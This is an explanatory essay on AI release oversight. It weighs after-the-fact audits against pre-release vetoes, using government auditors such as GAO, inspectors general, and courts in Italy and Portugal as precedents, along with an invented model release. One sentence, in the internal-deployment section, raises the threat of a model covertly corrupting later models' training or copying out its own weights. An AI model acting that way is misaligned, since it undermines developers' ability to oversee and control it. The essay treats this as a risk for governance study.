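# Audit after release or veto before it: safety oversight of fast AI model releases

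## What is the difference between auditing a release and being able to stop it?

When an AI company has trained a new model, it must decide whether to release it, to whom, and when. An overseer is any person or body that checks this decision but does not make it, such as a company safety team, a board committee, an outside testing group, or a government agency. Some overseers conduct a retrospective audit, which means they review the decision after the company has made it and report what they find. Others have a pre-release veto, which means they can hold the model back until they agree to its release. The choice between the two matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because developers replace them quickly and cannot always withdraw one after release.

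Governments have faced the same choice for much longer over public money. An inspector general is an official who looks for waste, fraud and abuse in a government agency without running any of its programmes. The Congressional Research Service counted 70 such offices across the US government in July 2026 (*Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2026). Their staff audit, investigate and make recommendations, and report to both the head of the agency and Congress. A supreme audit institution does similar work for a whole state, from outside the departments it examines. The American one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A 1921 act set it up to investigate the use of public funds, report its findings and recommend savings. Both kinds of office normally produce reports that recommend what others should fix.

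### What an overseer may be able to do

The table lists the powers from weakest to strongest. A stay is a fixed-length pause that ends automatically unless someone renews it or replaces it with a decision.

| Power | What the overseer can do | Who has to act next | Who carries the blame if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Read records, question staff, test the model | The overseer, who has to find the problem | The developer |
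| Report | Tell the board, a legislature or the public | Whoever reads the report | The developer |
| Recommend | Propose a particular change | The developer, which may decline | The developer, more heavily if it ignored the advice |
| Delay for a fixed time (a stay) | Pause the release for a set number of days | The overseer, before the time runs out | The developer for the release, the overseer for wasting the pause |
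| Refuse (a veto) | Hold the release until it agrees | The developer, which has to satisfy the overseer | Both, if the overseer agreed and harm followed; the overseer for a needless refusal |
| Withdraw | Order a released model out of use | The developer, which has to shut the model off | The developer for the release, the overseer for a late or mistaken order |

Every other row depends on the power to look. Members of the auditors' world body, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), first adopted the statement of principles called *The Lima Declaration* (2019) in 1977. *The Lima Declaration* says auditors should have access to all records on financial management, the right to request any information they think necessary, and deadlines for getting it.

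An auditor's recommendation leaves the decision with the organization being audited. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency's management evaluates an inspector general's recommendations and issues its own "management decision", which may be that no action is necessary. The inspector general's leverage is publicity, since it must send the recommendation to the agency's head and the relevant committees of Congress, and post it online within three days.

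Audit advice does get results, but at a pace that the recipient largely sets. About 77% of the recommendations GAO made between 2011 and 2026 on duplication and cost savings have led to action, according to a GAO official quoted by FedScoop. That figure covers only one part of GAO's work and doesn't measure how long each change took. GAO also estimated that the recommendations still open at the end of fiscal 2025 could save at least $132 billion to $251 billion. Acting late on those recommendations can still save money, but a late fix to an AI model may come after the damage.

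The biggest difference in the table is between recommending and delaying, and it concerns what happens when the overseer does nothing. The release goes ahead if an auditor is busy, short of staff or unsure, but it waits if a veto-holder is busy. A stay falls between the two because it blocks the release only temporarily.

Responsibility for a decision also shifts when an overseer can block it. INTOSAI distinguishes pre-audit, a review before an administrative or financial act, from post-audit, a review after it. It says pre-audit can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs who is responsible, while post-audit highlights the responsibility of the people who made the decision. It also holds that a government alone must answer for what it does or fails to do. Pointing to an auditor's findings is no excuse, unless those findings are legally enforceable judgments. INTOSAI's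 declaration is about public spending, so applying it to AI companies is a small stretch, but the reasoning carries over well enough. A company that had an overseer's consent has at least a partial excuse, unlike one that ignored advice.

Withdrawal comes last in the table because it overturns a decision that is already in force and that customers may have come to rely on. It protects less than that position suggests, because it works only after the model is out and does not work at all for one kind of release.

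### The steps of a release, and which ones a developer can undo

An AI model reaches people in steps, although "release" usually means a launch day. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model for dangerous abilities. Often while testing continues, the company's own staff start using the model (internal deployment). A limited preview then gives access to chosen customers, and public access opens the model to everyone through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

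*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use before release at weeks or months, and at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said at the time that it did not plan a general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The known period for GPT-5 is shorter. METR, an outside evaluator, had the model for three weeks before the public did, though OpenAI may have been testing it for longer.

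*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the work of two researchers who introduced much of the vocabulary for these steps. Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, in which each point trades control against openness. Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which the developer offers a model only through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Staged release means opening the model to successive groups, with a check before each step.

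A developer can reverse nearly everything up to the end of testing, since it can shelve the model. Internal deployment is also easy to stop, but stopping it doesn't undo the work the model has already done. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model, or an employee misusing one, could corrupt the training of later models in ways that are hard to detect, or copy the weights out of the company. Outsiders also see the least at this stage. Users and journalists who find problems with a public product can embarrass a company into fixing them, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent pressure on internal use.

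With a preview or a public launch, the developer still runs the model on servers it controls. It can change the safety filters, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out. These measures stop people from doing more with the model but don't reverse what they have already done.

Once weights are published, however, no one can roll back all the existing copies, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or reposted. The developer can release a repaired version, but the people running the copies may never install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight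 AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

A leak of model weights has the same effect as publishing them, but without anyone having decided to do so. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that in either case the developer cannot shut down what others build with the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

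Tse and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the main benefits of publishing a model's weights, since researchers who have them can check a developer's claims against what the model does. But nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published, so outsiders can examine a model most closely when it is too late to stop its release.

Some developers leave a gap between offering hosted access to a model and publishing its weights, while others leave none. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened its Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were each announced and published on the same day. Five hand-picked cases cannot show what is typical, but in three of them there was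 no period of public use in which a problem could surface while the developer could still shut off access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* recommends such a period for any developer that plans to publish weights. Tse and colleagues would also set more cautious warning levels in pre-release tests of open models. Both precautions are compatible with publishing weights, and Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of doing so may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

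### Who the overseers are

Four kinds of overseer might act at these steps. An internal safety team tests the model and advises the executives who decide whether to release it. A board committee oversees those executives. An outside evaluator, such as METR, tests models for the companies that develop them. A government agency acts under a law or by agreement with the developer.

INTOSAI's distinction between internal and external audit fits them fairly well. A safety team is in the position of an internal auditor, who works under the head of the organisation being examined, however much independence the rules try to provide. Evaluators and agencies are external, but that alone does not make them strong. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 depended on OpenAI giving it access. The European AI Office receives descriptions of how models are being used from companies that signed the EU's code of practice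 for general-purpose AI, which is a form of looking. In principle, any of the four could hold any power in the table. A company could give its safety team a veto, and a legislature could give its agency only the right to read files.

### One invented model, followed twice

Suppose a company, Larkfield, finishes training a model, Heron, at the start of week 1. Staff begin using it in week 2. Forty security firms get a preview in week 7, the public gets access at the start of week 11, and Larkfield plans to publish the weights eleven days after that. Larkfield's file on Heron contains a mistake because the company tested an early version for hacking ability and never repeated the tests on the final version, which is much better at hacking.

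With an auditor, Larkfield releases Heron on schedule. The auditor starts its review after the launch and notices in week 20 that the version numbers do not match. It reruns the tests, publishes the result, and recommends that Larkfield restrict Heron and always test the final version. Larkfield agrees and adds a filter to the hosted model the same afternoon. By then the weights have been public for about eight weeks. Hosting sites take them down on request, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Larkfield is clearly responsible for the mistake and will probably not repeat it with its next model.

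With a veto over public access, the overseer can stop the launch. Larkfield submits its file in week 8. The overseer asks which version the tests covered, finds the answer unsatisfactory and refuses consent. Larkfield repeats the tests, adds safeguards, gets consent in week 13 and launches in week 14 without releasing the weights. The public never gets the unsafe version. People with harmless uses for Heron wait three extra weeks, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the hacking would have been. But the veto covers only public access, so Larkfield's staff have been using the untested version since week 2 and the forty firms since week 7.

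The veto-holder does less well if no test would have caught the flaw. Suppose Heron becomes dangerous only when users connect it to other software in a way nobody foresaw. The file looks clean, so the overseer consents in week 10. Heron goes out on time, and the weights follow in week 12. When the trouble appears in week 20, Larkfield points to the consent, and the overseer that should investigate the release is the one that approved it. Auditors call this a self-review threat. A separate auditor would have no earlier decision of its own to defend, but it would also be too late to stop the release of the weights.

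Much would also depend on what the overseer had agreed to in week 10. If it had consented to the whole release, it would have given up its veto before the public had tried the model, and it could not have stopped the weights from going out. If Larkfield had needed a second consent for the weights, the overseer could have learned from eleven days of public use before deciding on the one step that Larkfield could not reverse.

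## Why do government watchdogs usually recommend rather than block?

Section 2 of INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration* calls effective pre-audit, the checking of spending in advance, "indispensable for the sound management of public funds". Each country decides, according to its own law and circumstances, whether its supreme audit institution or another audit body does this. But every supreme audit institution must carry out post-audits, which check spending afterward. INTOSAI doubts that the state's top auditor should always do the pre-audit too, because that creates extra work and blurs responsibility.

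Those doubts could also apply to an AI company. Other reasons for not letting watchdogs block actions come from the US Constitution's division of power between Congress and the President, and have little to do with a private developer.

### The amount of work

INTOSAI's advice on sampling helps explain its complaint about excessive work. Because an audit can rarely cover everything, INTOSAI tells auditors to take samples large enough to judge the quality of the whole. Sampling works after payments are made because those outside the sample have already gone out, and auditors can examine more of them if the sample looks bad. An auditor who must approve every payment can't rely on a sample, because each unexamined payment either waits or goes through unchecked.

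A government department makes more payments in a day than an AI developer releases models in a year. If an overseer had to consent only to major releases, the workload objection would be much weaker. However, each review would take far more work than checking a payment, and the number of reviews would depend on what counts as a release. Developers also adjust safety filters, connect models to new tools and replace one version with another. In the invented case above, Larkfield's mistake with Heron came from this sort of change, because the company tested one version and released a different one. A rule that covers only new models could miss such changes, but extending it to every change would bring back the workload problem.

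INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration* also treats post-audit as appropriate for businesses in which the state owns a large share, and calls for the published reports to protect trade secrets. This is the closest the Declaration comes to covering a private AI developer, but it is weak evidence against a veto, because those audits deal with economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and a badly run state company does not usually create an irreversible danger.

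Under Section 1 of INTOSAI's own statement of what audit is for, however, auditors should reveal problems "early enough to make it possible to take corrective action". An audit some months later meets that standard for most spending, since a government can still recover money or change a programme, but an audit of model weights would have to come before they are published.

### Who answers for the decision

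INTOSAI also objects that pre-audit blurs responsibility. It says that when it is clear who made a decision, post-audit may lead to compensation and keep the same breach from happening again.

But for that to happen, someone must be able to act on the findings. Where an auditor's findings aren't legally enforceable, INTOSAI wants the auditor to be able to take them to the authority that can act, and to require the accountable party to accept responsibility. A government department has a minister or agency head, with a legislature above them. An AI company has a board, shareholders, customers and the courts, but it is much less certain that any of them would act on an auditor's report and hold the company responsible.

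A legislature could also limit the blurring by giving an overseer a veto but providing that the overseer's consent is no defence if the model causes harm. INTOSAI already applies this rule to governments, and the law would extend it to companies. It would deal with legal liability but probably not with public blame, because Larkfield would still tell reporters that the overseer had approved Heron.

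### Why inspectors general don't run programmes

The U.S. *Inspector General Act of 1978* created inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies. They can see all of an agency's records on the programmes they oversee and can subpoena documents from outside the government. The agency's head supervises them in general terms but may not stop them from starting or finishing an audit.

Congress directed inspectors general to audit, investigate, recommend and report. They also review proposed laws and regulations, not just past events, but that review ends in a recommendation too. None of these duties lets an inspector general halt a programme.

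Congress also limited the duties an agency could add to the inspector general's job. The agency head may transfer other related offices and functions to the inspector general, but not "program operating responsibilities" (*5 U.S.C. § 422*). The text does not mention vetoes, but it probably rules out requiring the inspector general to approve every grant, because approving each grant is part of running the grant programme.

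Congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its audit and investigation units, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who reported directly to the department's head and did not run any programmes. Congress created that post in 1976 and used it as the model for the 1978 act. The Senate committee behind the act wanted to remove the conflict of interest that arises when the person running a programme is also in charge of its auditors.

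Giving auditors power over the programme they audit would also create this conflict. Inspectors general must follow GAO's auditing standards, the "Yellow Book", when they conduct audits. Under those standards, taking on management's role or reviewing their own work threatens auditors' independence.

Since the fraud in pandemic relief programmes, both the Biden and second Trump administrations have involved inspectors general in developing anti-fraud programmes. The Congressional Research Service warns that the inspectors general may later have to audit, and perhaps criticise, procedures they helped to design.

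Suppose an inspector general advises a benefits agency to check applicants' identities against a particular database, and the agency agrees. Two years later it turns out that the database was out of date and thousands of false claims got through. The inspector general's staff now have to audit the scheme, and if they conclude that the design was poor, they are criticising their own office. They may be honest about it, but outsiders cannot easily tell, because independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", in the words of a GAO report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A veto would make the problem worse, because the agency was free to reject the advice, whereas under a veto the scheme could not have gone ahead without the inspector general's consent.

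INTOSAI similarly lets auditors give expert opinions, but the administration alone is responsible for accepting or rejecting them, and the advice must not anticipate later audit findings. It makes an exception for rules on accounting procedures, which it says governments should adopt only after the supreme audit institution has agreed to them. This gives auditors a veto over the rules but not over individual payments. An AI overseer with the same power could veto a developer's testing methods but not the release of a particular model. Some self-review would remain, since an overseer that approved a poor method may be slow to blame it for a bad release.

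The self-review threat does not depend on the US Constitution, so it applies fully to AI. But it is a reason only against having the same body decide on releases and investigate them afterwards. Separate overseers could do these two jobs, much as INTOSAI allows another institution to do the pre-audit. The drawback is that both would need access to the developer's systems and staff who can test AI models for dangerous abilities.

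### The seven-day letter

Inspectors general have one fast procedure for emergencies. When one learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems", the U.S. Code requires an immediate report to the head of the agency, who then has seven calendar days to send it to the relevant committees of Congress. The head can attach comments but cannot change the report.

The inspector general's warning doesn't stop the programme, which continues during the seven days and also afterwards unless the agency or Congress intervenes. The advantage is that the inspector general makes no operating decision and therefore has little to defend in a later audit.

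In the Heron case, Larkfield planned to publish the weights eleven days after the public launch. If an auditor with this power had noticed the mismatched versions on launch day, and Larkfield's chief executive had been required to forward the report to a regulator within a week, the regulator would have received it at least four days before the weights were due out. That is enough time to stop their publication if the regulator has the power and is prepared to use it quickly, but not if it first needs to run its own tests. The procedure does not help an auditor who starts work weeks after the launch, as in the original story, because the report cannot come before the inspection.

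### How GAO stopped checking payments in advance

GAO originally had much more control over individual payments. Its staff examined the vouchers behind government spending, sometimes before payment. If the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, disallowed a payment, the official who had made it could have to repay the money personally. Officials therefore had a strong reason to get GAO's agreement first.

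The early Comptrollers General took a broad view of this authority. In 1923 the first, John McCarl, disregarded the Attorney General's reading of a law on pay. He wrote that only Congress could hear an appeal from his office's decisions, and that no other official's opinion determined his duty. GAO's annual report for 1924 described its rulings on spending as "quasi-judicial".

Checking vouchers centrally became impractical as government grew, especially during the Second World War. The Accounting and Auditing Act of 1950 made agencies responsible for their own accounting and internal controls, and GAO moved towards auditing spending afterwards and judging whether those controls worked. Congress also directed the Comptroller General to conduct audits "as an agent of the Congress".

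So the agencies took over the check before payment. The AI equivalent would be for a company's own safety team to clear each release and for an outside auditor to examine whether the team does its job properly. INTOSAI recommends a similar division, with the external auditor assessing the internal one. This saves the outside auditor a great deal of work, but it makes the protection before release only as strong as the internal team. And a company that releases a few major models a year has nothing close to the volume of vouchers that helped to end GAO's system.

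### Bowsher v. Synar and the power to remove an official

Congress tried to give the Comptroller General a binding role again in 1985. Under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit, two budget offices estimated the deficit each year and calculated any cuts needed to meet the limit. The Comptroller General reviewed their work and reported his own conclusions. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in that report.

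In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck this arrangement down because of who controls the Comptroller General and what the law required him to do.

The President appoints the Comptroller General, but only Congress can begin his removal. Besides impeaching him, Congress can remove him by joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Court thought these grounds were broad enough to cover almost any disagreement with Congress, and it adopted a lower court's view that an official must fear and obey whoever can remove him. It therefore treated the Comptroller General as an officer under Congress's control.

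The Court then found that the Comptroller General was executing the law, because he had to interpret the act and make judgments about the facts to write his report, and the result bound the President. Congress cannot execute laws itself, so it cannot have an officer under its control do so.

Justice White disagreed. He pointed out that Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for specified causes and after a hearing, and he thought removal was unlikely in practice. The majority replied that the separation of powers could not depend on whether an officer was on good terms with Congress. It also rejected waiting until Congress had used its removal power, because the Comptroller General's wish to avoid dismissal was enough to influence him. Chief Justice Burger wrote for five justices, two more agreed with the result for their own reasons, and two dissented.

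If Congress passed an AI safety law and let GAO decide whether each new model complied, the Supreme Court's ruling in Bowsher v. Synar would be a serious obstacle, because GAO would be interpreting the law, applying it to facts, and making decisions that bind the company. GAO could still study the releases and report on them.

The ruling would not prevent an executive agency from holding the same power, since the President or the President's appointees would control the agency. It also does not explain why inspectors general cannot block agency actions. Under the U.S. Code, the President can remove the main departments' inspectors general, so giving them a veto would not put executive power under Congress's control. Congress kept them out of operations to protect their independence. The Court contrasted the American system with parliamentary ones such as Britain's, so the obstacle need not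 exist elsewhere. Some countries have given their auditors power to block spending.

The constitutional rule therefore has little to do with who may oversee a private developer, but the Court's point about removal applies much more widely. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of the safety team, or a developer can end an outside evaluator's access, the overseer has a reason to please the people it is checking, whether it holds a veto or only writes reports.

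### How often recommendations work

The case for leaving watchdogs without a veto is stronger if people follow their advice, and they mostly follow GAO's. GAO's *Performance* page gives an implementation rate of 78% for past recommendations in fiscal 2026, slightly below its target of 80%. The rate was between 70% and 77% in each of the previous five years, though GAO began using a five-year rate in fiscal 2025, so the older figures are not strictly comparable.

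Most of the advice counted as addressed was addressed in full, at least where GAO publishes the breakdown. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) divides the 77% rate for advice on duplication and cost savings into 72% fully addressed and 5% partly addressed. Congress isn't obviously better than the agencies at acting on GAO's advice. Nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2000 were unresolved as of April 2026, according to FEDmanager's article *GAO* (2026).

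These figures are GAO's report on its own success, and some agencies might have made the same changes without its recommendations. The rate also counts every recommendation equally, so it doesn't show whether the 22% that agencies did not carry out were trivial or the most important. This matters a lot for AI safety, because a developer could accept nine recommendations about paperwork and refuse the one about withholding a model's weights.

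The U.S. Code gives the head of an agency twelve months from an inspector general's report to complete the action that management has decided on. If the agency misses the deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in every semiannual report until it is done, so the penalty for being late is repeated publicity. These reports must also list unfinished recommendations and the value of savings that management accepted or refused. The law does not require a single implementation rate like GAO's, which makes it hard to say how well inspectors general do as a group.

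*Oversight diminished*, by the Partnership for Public Service, found that watchdogs' semiannual reports for the second half of fiscal 2025 took 106 days to become public after the period ended, compared with an average of 53 days in 2020–2024. A 43-day government shutdown probably explains some of the delay. Individual recommendations should still become public within days, but the semiannual reports show which ones an agency has not carried out.

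AI developers may act on recommendations less often than agencies do, because an outside AI evaluator lacks some of GAO's advantages. GAO works for the legislature that sets the agencies' budgets, and GAO (2026) counted 46 appearances before 31 congressional committees and subcommittees in fiscal 2025, when it made 1,833 new recommendations. An agency that ignores GAO may have to explain itself to the people who control its money. An evaluator working under a contract with a developer has no such backing and may not be free to publish.

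But a software company can move much faster than a government department. Larkfield added a filter to Heron the same afternoon it received the auditor's advice, and no agency could rewrite a benefits programme that quickly. GAO's five-year rate is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI developer would take. It does show that an overseer without a veto can get most of its recommendations adopted when a legislature backs it, and that about a fifth may still be outstanding years later. If a dangerous model's weights are about to become public, the developer's refusal of a single recommendation could be enough to cause the harm, and the overseer would have no further step to take.

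## What happened when public auditors could block things in advance?

Ontario, Italy and Portugal have required an auditor to approve certain government acts in advance. In the United States, a complaint to GAO can delay a government contract for up to 100 days. Australia's Auditor-General reviewed advertising campaigns before launch for almost two years but could not block them. Governments have since weakened, ended or moved to limit four of these five powers, which looks like revenge in only some cases.

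### Ontario's veto over government advertising

Ontario's Government Advertising Act, 2004 was meant to stop a government from using public money to advertise its own party. From late 2005, government offices had to submit most advertisements to the Auditor General and could run only those that passed. The act set standards but let the auditor decide what counted as partisan, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2015). That discretion mattered because an ad can promote a government without naming a party. In 2014 the act was still the only law of its kind in Canada, according to the *Review of Government Advertising* (2014). A member of the federal parliament had proposed a national version, but the bill did not get past first reading.

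In 2015 Ontario's Liberal government moved to replace the auditor's judgment of whether government ads were partisan with a short list of criteria. The Auditor General, Bonnie Lysyk, warned that the change would remove almost every protection against partisan ads, and said she would ask the government to relieve her of the reviews if it passed (Auditor General of Ontario, *Government Ads Could Become Partisan, Auditor General says in Special Report*, 2015). It passed as part of a budget bill, and she still had to approve the ads. Under the new rules, the auditor can reject an ad as partisan only if it shows or names an elected member, uses a party's logo or colour, or directly criticises a party or member. Lysyk called her approval "a foregone conclusion" in the *2016 Annual Report* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2016). Her wish to give up the reviews makes sense, because the government could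 still tell voters that the auditor had cleared its ads when she could hardly refuse to approve them.

The auditors kept reporting which ads would have failed the old rules, and their reports are the best evidence of what the veto had prevented. The old rules banned ads intended to make the government look good or its critics look bad. By that standard, the government spent $13 million on partisan ads in 2021–22, nearly 20% of its advertising, according to CTV News' *Ontario government spent $13M on 'partisan' ads, auditor general says*. In another year it spent about $25 million, three quarters of the total, according to TVO's *Most Ontario government ads last year were partisan*. Global News later reported that the government spent a record $104.6 million on advertising in a single year, triple the previous year's total. Roughly 65% went to two campaigns about the economy, which the auditor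 found complied with the current law but would have broken the old one.

The old law might not have saved that money, since the government could have rewritten the ads and spent just as much. Advertising budgets also change for other reasons, such as the pandemic. And the office that judged the ads partisan had itself lost the power to stop them. Still, Ontario's government ran large campaigns that the old rules would probably have blocked in that form.

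The Progressive Conservatives criticized the 2015 change while in opposition and promised in 2018 to reverse it. They dropped the promise once in government, so the weaker test has remained in place despite a change of governing party.

### Australia's review before launch

Australia tried a milder approach under guidelines that took effect in June 2008. A government advertising campaign could launch only after the head of the department running it certified that it followed the rules. For campaigns costing more than A$250,000, the Auditor-General also sent the responsible minister a report on whether the campaign complied, according to Government Career. The report gave "limited assurance", meaning the auditor did less checking than in a full audit and reported whether anything suggested a breach.

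The Auditor-General could not refuse a campaign, but a minister who launched one after a bad report would have had to defend it in public. According to a committee report from the Parliament of Australia, the rule changed what departments did straight away, because they had to make sure that each campaign met the guidelines and that the Auditor-General could review it.

The government had promised to review the arrangement before July 2010. On 27 January 2010 it appointed Allan Hawke to do so, and the Auditor-General's role ended on 31 March. *The unkindest cut* (Murphy 2010) reports that the Auditor-General, Ian McPhee, had "stumbled on" the news only days before. The committee that took over advised departments but gave ministers no assurance.

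Hawke's report gave two reasons for the change. The reviews could compromise the Auditor-General's independence, or appear to, and department heads had complained that the reviews undermined their own accountability. The department heads' claim concerned the parliamentary committee examining his report, according to the Parliament of Australia. INTOSAI raises the same objections to pre-audit, though in a different setting, and here they were more than an excuse. An Auditor-General had warned that whoever ran the guidelines could be "drawn into the policy and political debate", as Government Career reported. Rob Oakeshott, who chaired parliament's public accounts and audit committee, later said that by the end of its inquiry every member agreed the job was wrong for the Auditor-General.

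The government may have had good reasons, but it still removed an awkward reviewer at short notice and replaced it with a weaker one. The removed reviewer could only report, so an overseer can lose its role even without a veto.

### Italy's court and the Messina bridge

Italy's Court of Audit (*Corte dei conti*) has a much stronger power over much bigger decisions. It checks whether certain government acts are legal before they take effect. These include resolutions of CIPESS, a committee of ministers that approves large public investments. The court's check comes after officials sign a resolution and before it appears in the official gazette (CIPESS, 2025).

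On 6 August 2025 the Italian government committee CIPESS approved a €13.5 billion bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland. In September Valeria Franchi, a magistrate at Italy's Court of Audit, sent the government six pages of questions, which Corriere della Calabria's *Il Ponte sullo Stretto e i dubbi della Corte dei Conti* (2026) quotes at length. She wrote that the resolution read more like a list of what each public body had done than an assessment of their findings. She also noted that the accounting firm KPMG had certified a cost of about €10.48 billion on 25 July, while the budget CIPESS approved twelve days later put it at about €10.51 billion.

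The court refused to register the resolution on 29 October. Landolfi's *The reasons for the stop* reported that the court found breaches of European environmental and procurement rules. The transport regulator had also never given an opinion on the planned tolls. The court judged only whether the decision was lawful and took no position on whether the bridge was a good idea. It later also refused an addition to the agreement between the infrastructure ministry and the state company in charge of the bridge, according to 9colonne.

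Newsday (2025) reported that Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, called the first refusal "an intolerable intrusion" and promised to go ahead. The government soon softened its tone. Matteo Salvini, the transport minister and the bridge's main sponsor, said Italy had waited a century and could wait "a century and two months", according to Arab News' *Italy court stalls Sicily bridge, triggers PM fury*.

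Italian law lets a cabinet get around such a refusal by insisting on its decision. The court must then register the act with a reservation and inform parliament. CityNow's *Ponte sullo Stretto, il Mit* (2026) reported that Salvini's ministry said in January 2026 that it wanted full registration instead. The ministry was responding to the court's magistrates, who feared that a draft decree on the bridge would curb their powers. CityNow's *Cdm, via libera al decreto sul Ponte* (2026) reported that the version the cabinet approved in February put no limits on the court and dropped a plan for a special commissioner for the bridge. The decree committed the ministry to updating the financial plan, getting the regulator's opinion on the tolls and completing the environmental steps. Angelo Bonelli, an opposition politician, accused Salvini of using the same decree to narrow a separate technical review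 of the project.

In late November 2026, more than a year after the refusal, the court was still waiting for a new resolution, its president, Guido Carlino, said in Tempostretto's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Carlino* (2026). In December Salvini expected a decision in early 2027, according to StrettoWeb's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini svela i tempi a Porta a Porta* (2026). The court had issued its refusal less than three months after the committee's vote. Since then, most of the delay has come from the government preparing its new case, so a faster court would not have saved the bridge's supporters much of the more than a year they have lost.

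The court's power to refuse may also have given someone a reason to try to corrupt it. In June 2026 Rome prosecutors announced a corruption investigation into a former deputy president of the court, a lawyer who had sat on the bridge company's board, and a businessman. Prosecutors allege that the lawyer and the businessman offered to help the judge get public posts after he retired if he worked for the bridge's approval. They also allege that the judge passed on confidential information about his colleagues' views, according to Avvenire's *Ponte sullo Stretto, la Procura di Roma indaga per corruzione* (2026). The bridge company denies any involvement, and the allegations are unproven. If they are true, the attempt failed, perhaps because a panel of judges made the decision and one member could not secure approval alone.

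### Was Italy's reform of the court retaliation?

The Italian Senate gave final approval to a reform of the Court of Audit on 27 December 2025, two months after the court stopped the bridge. The reform has older roots, though its timing makes it look like punishment. Diritto.it's *Legge 1/2026* (2026) traces it to a 2020 pandemic decree that temporarily shielded officials from liability so that they would make decisions faster. Italians call the underlying problem "fear of signing". An official who approves a contract may later have to repay the state for losses, so the safest choice is often to approve nothing.

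The new law caps that repayment at 30% of the damage or twice the official's annual pay, whichever is lower. It also changes the court's checks on public contracts, as LavoriPubblici's *Responsabilità amministrativa e Corte dei conti* (2026) explains. The deadlines are now binding, and if the court misses one, the law treats the act as registered. The court can refuse only with written reasons.

Registration also protects officials from liability for gross negligence, even when the court has missed its deadline. An official could therefore be safe from a claim because the court was busy. This is a worse form of the blurred responsibility that worries INTOSAI, because nobody may have examined the act. An AI law that copied the rule would let a developer launch a model if the overseer did not respond by the deadline, then use the lack of response as a defence.

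The argument over the court continued through 2026. In August its magistrates asked the government to postpone a follow-up decree, which they said threatened their independence and efficiency (Feleppa, 2026, *Corte dei Conti, i magistrati frenano la riforma*). A more promising change, reported in October, will allow the administration to answer objections and submit documents during the preventive check (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026, *Corte dei conti, il contraddittorio entra nel controllo preventivo*). This could let the court settle some problems without a refusal.

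### Portugal's prior visa

Portugal's Court of Auditors (*Tribunal de Contas*) has had a similar power over ordinary public contracts. According to The Portugal Post (2026), public bodies needed the court's approval, called a visa, before signing contracts worth more than €750,000, or €950,000 for a set of related contracts. The court also reviews contracts while they are running and after they end (Tribunal de Contas, 2025).

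In April 2026 the government announced that it would raise the threshold to €10 million, more than thirteen times the old level. For contracts above that, a public body could choose between the court's review and an internal control system certified by the state's finance inspectorate. A commentary in Público (2026) conceded that prior control had not always been perfect, but warned that a very large share of public contracts would now take effect without any check beforehand.

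No single refusal seems to have provoked the change. According to Essential Business' *State reforms will solve problems faced by Portuguese says minister* (2026), the minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias, presented it as a way to make the state work better for the Portuguese people. The Portugal Post notes that most EU countries rely on internal controls and later audits, so the old rule was unusual. The country's public finance watchdog objected that the budget framework law should have come first, according to Conselho das Finanças Públicas' *Parecer relativo à Proposta de Lei 72/XVII/1 (GOV)* (2026).

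The reform resembles the American change of 1950, when agencies took over from GAO the job of checking payments. It keeps the court's review for the largest contracts, though even there bodies with good controls of their own can avoid it. A size threshold greatly reduces the workload, but it is useful only if size is a good guide to risk. For contracts, size is a fair guide, because a small contract can lose only a small amount of money.

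### The American stay on disputed contracts

US law lets a company pause a federal contract without giving anyone a veto over it. A company that thinks an agency broke the rules in awarding a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a prompt protest automatically stops the agency from awarding the contract or, if it has already awarded it, from letting the work start. The pause lasts until GAO decides, normally within 100 days.

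An agency can override the stay by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not let it wait. If it has already awarded the contract, it can also override the stay by finding that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. GAO's final decision only recommends what the agency should do. The statute imposes the stay, so GAO doesn't have to prove anything or form a view before the contract stops.

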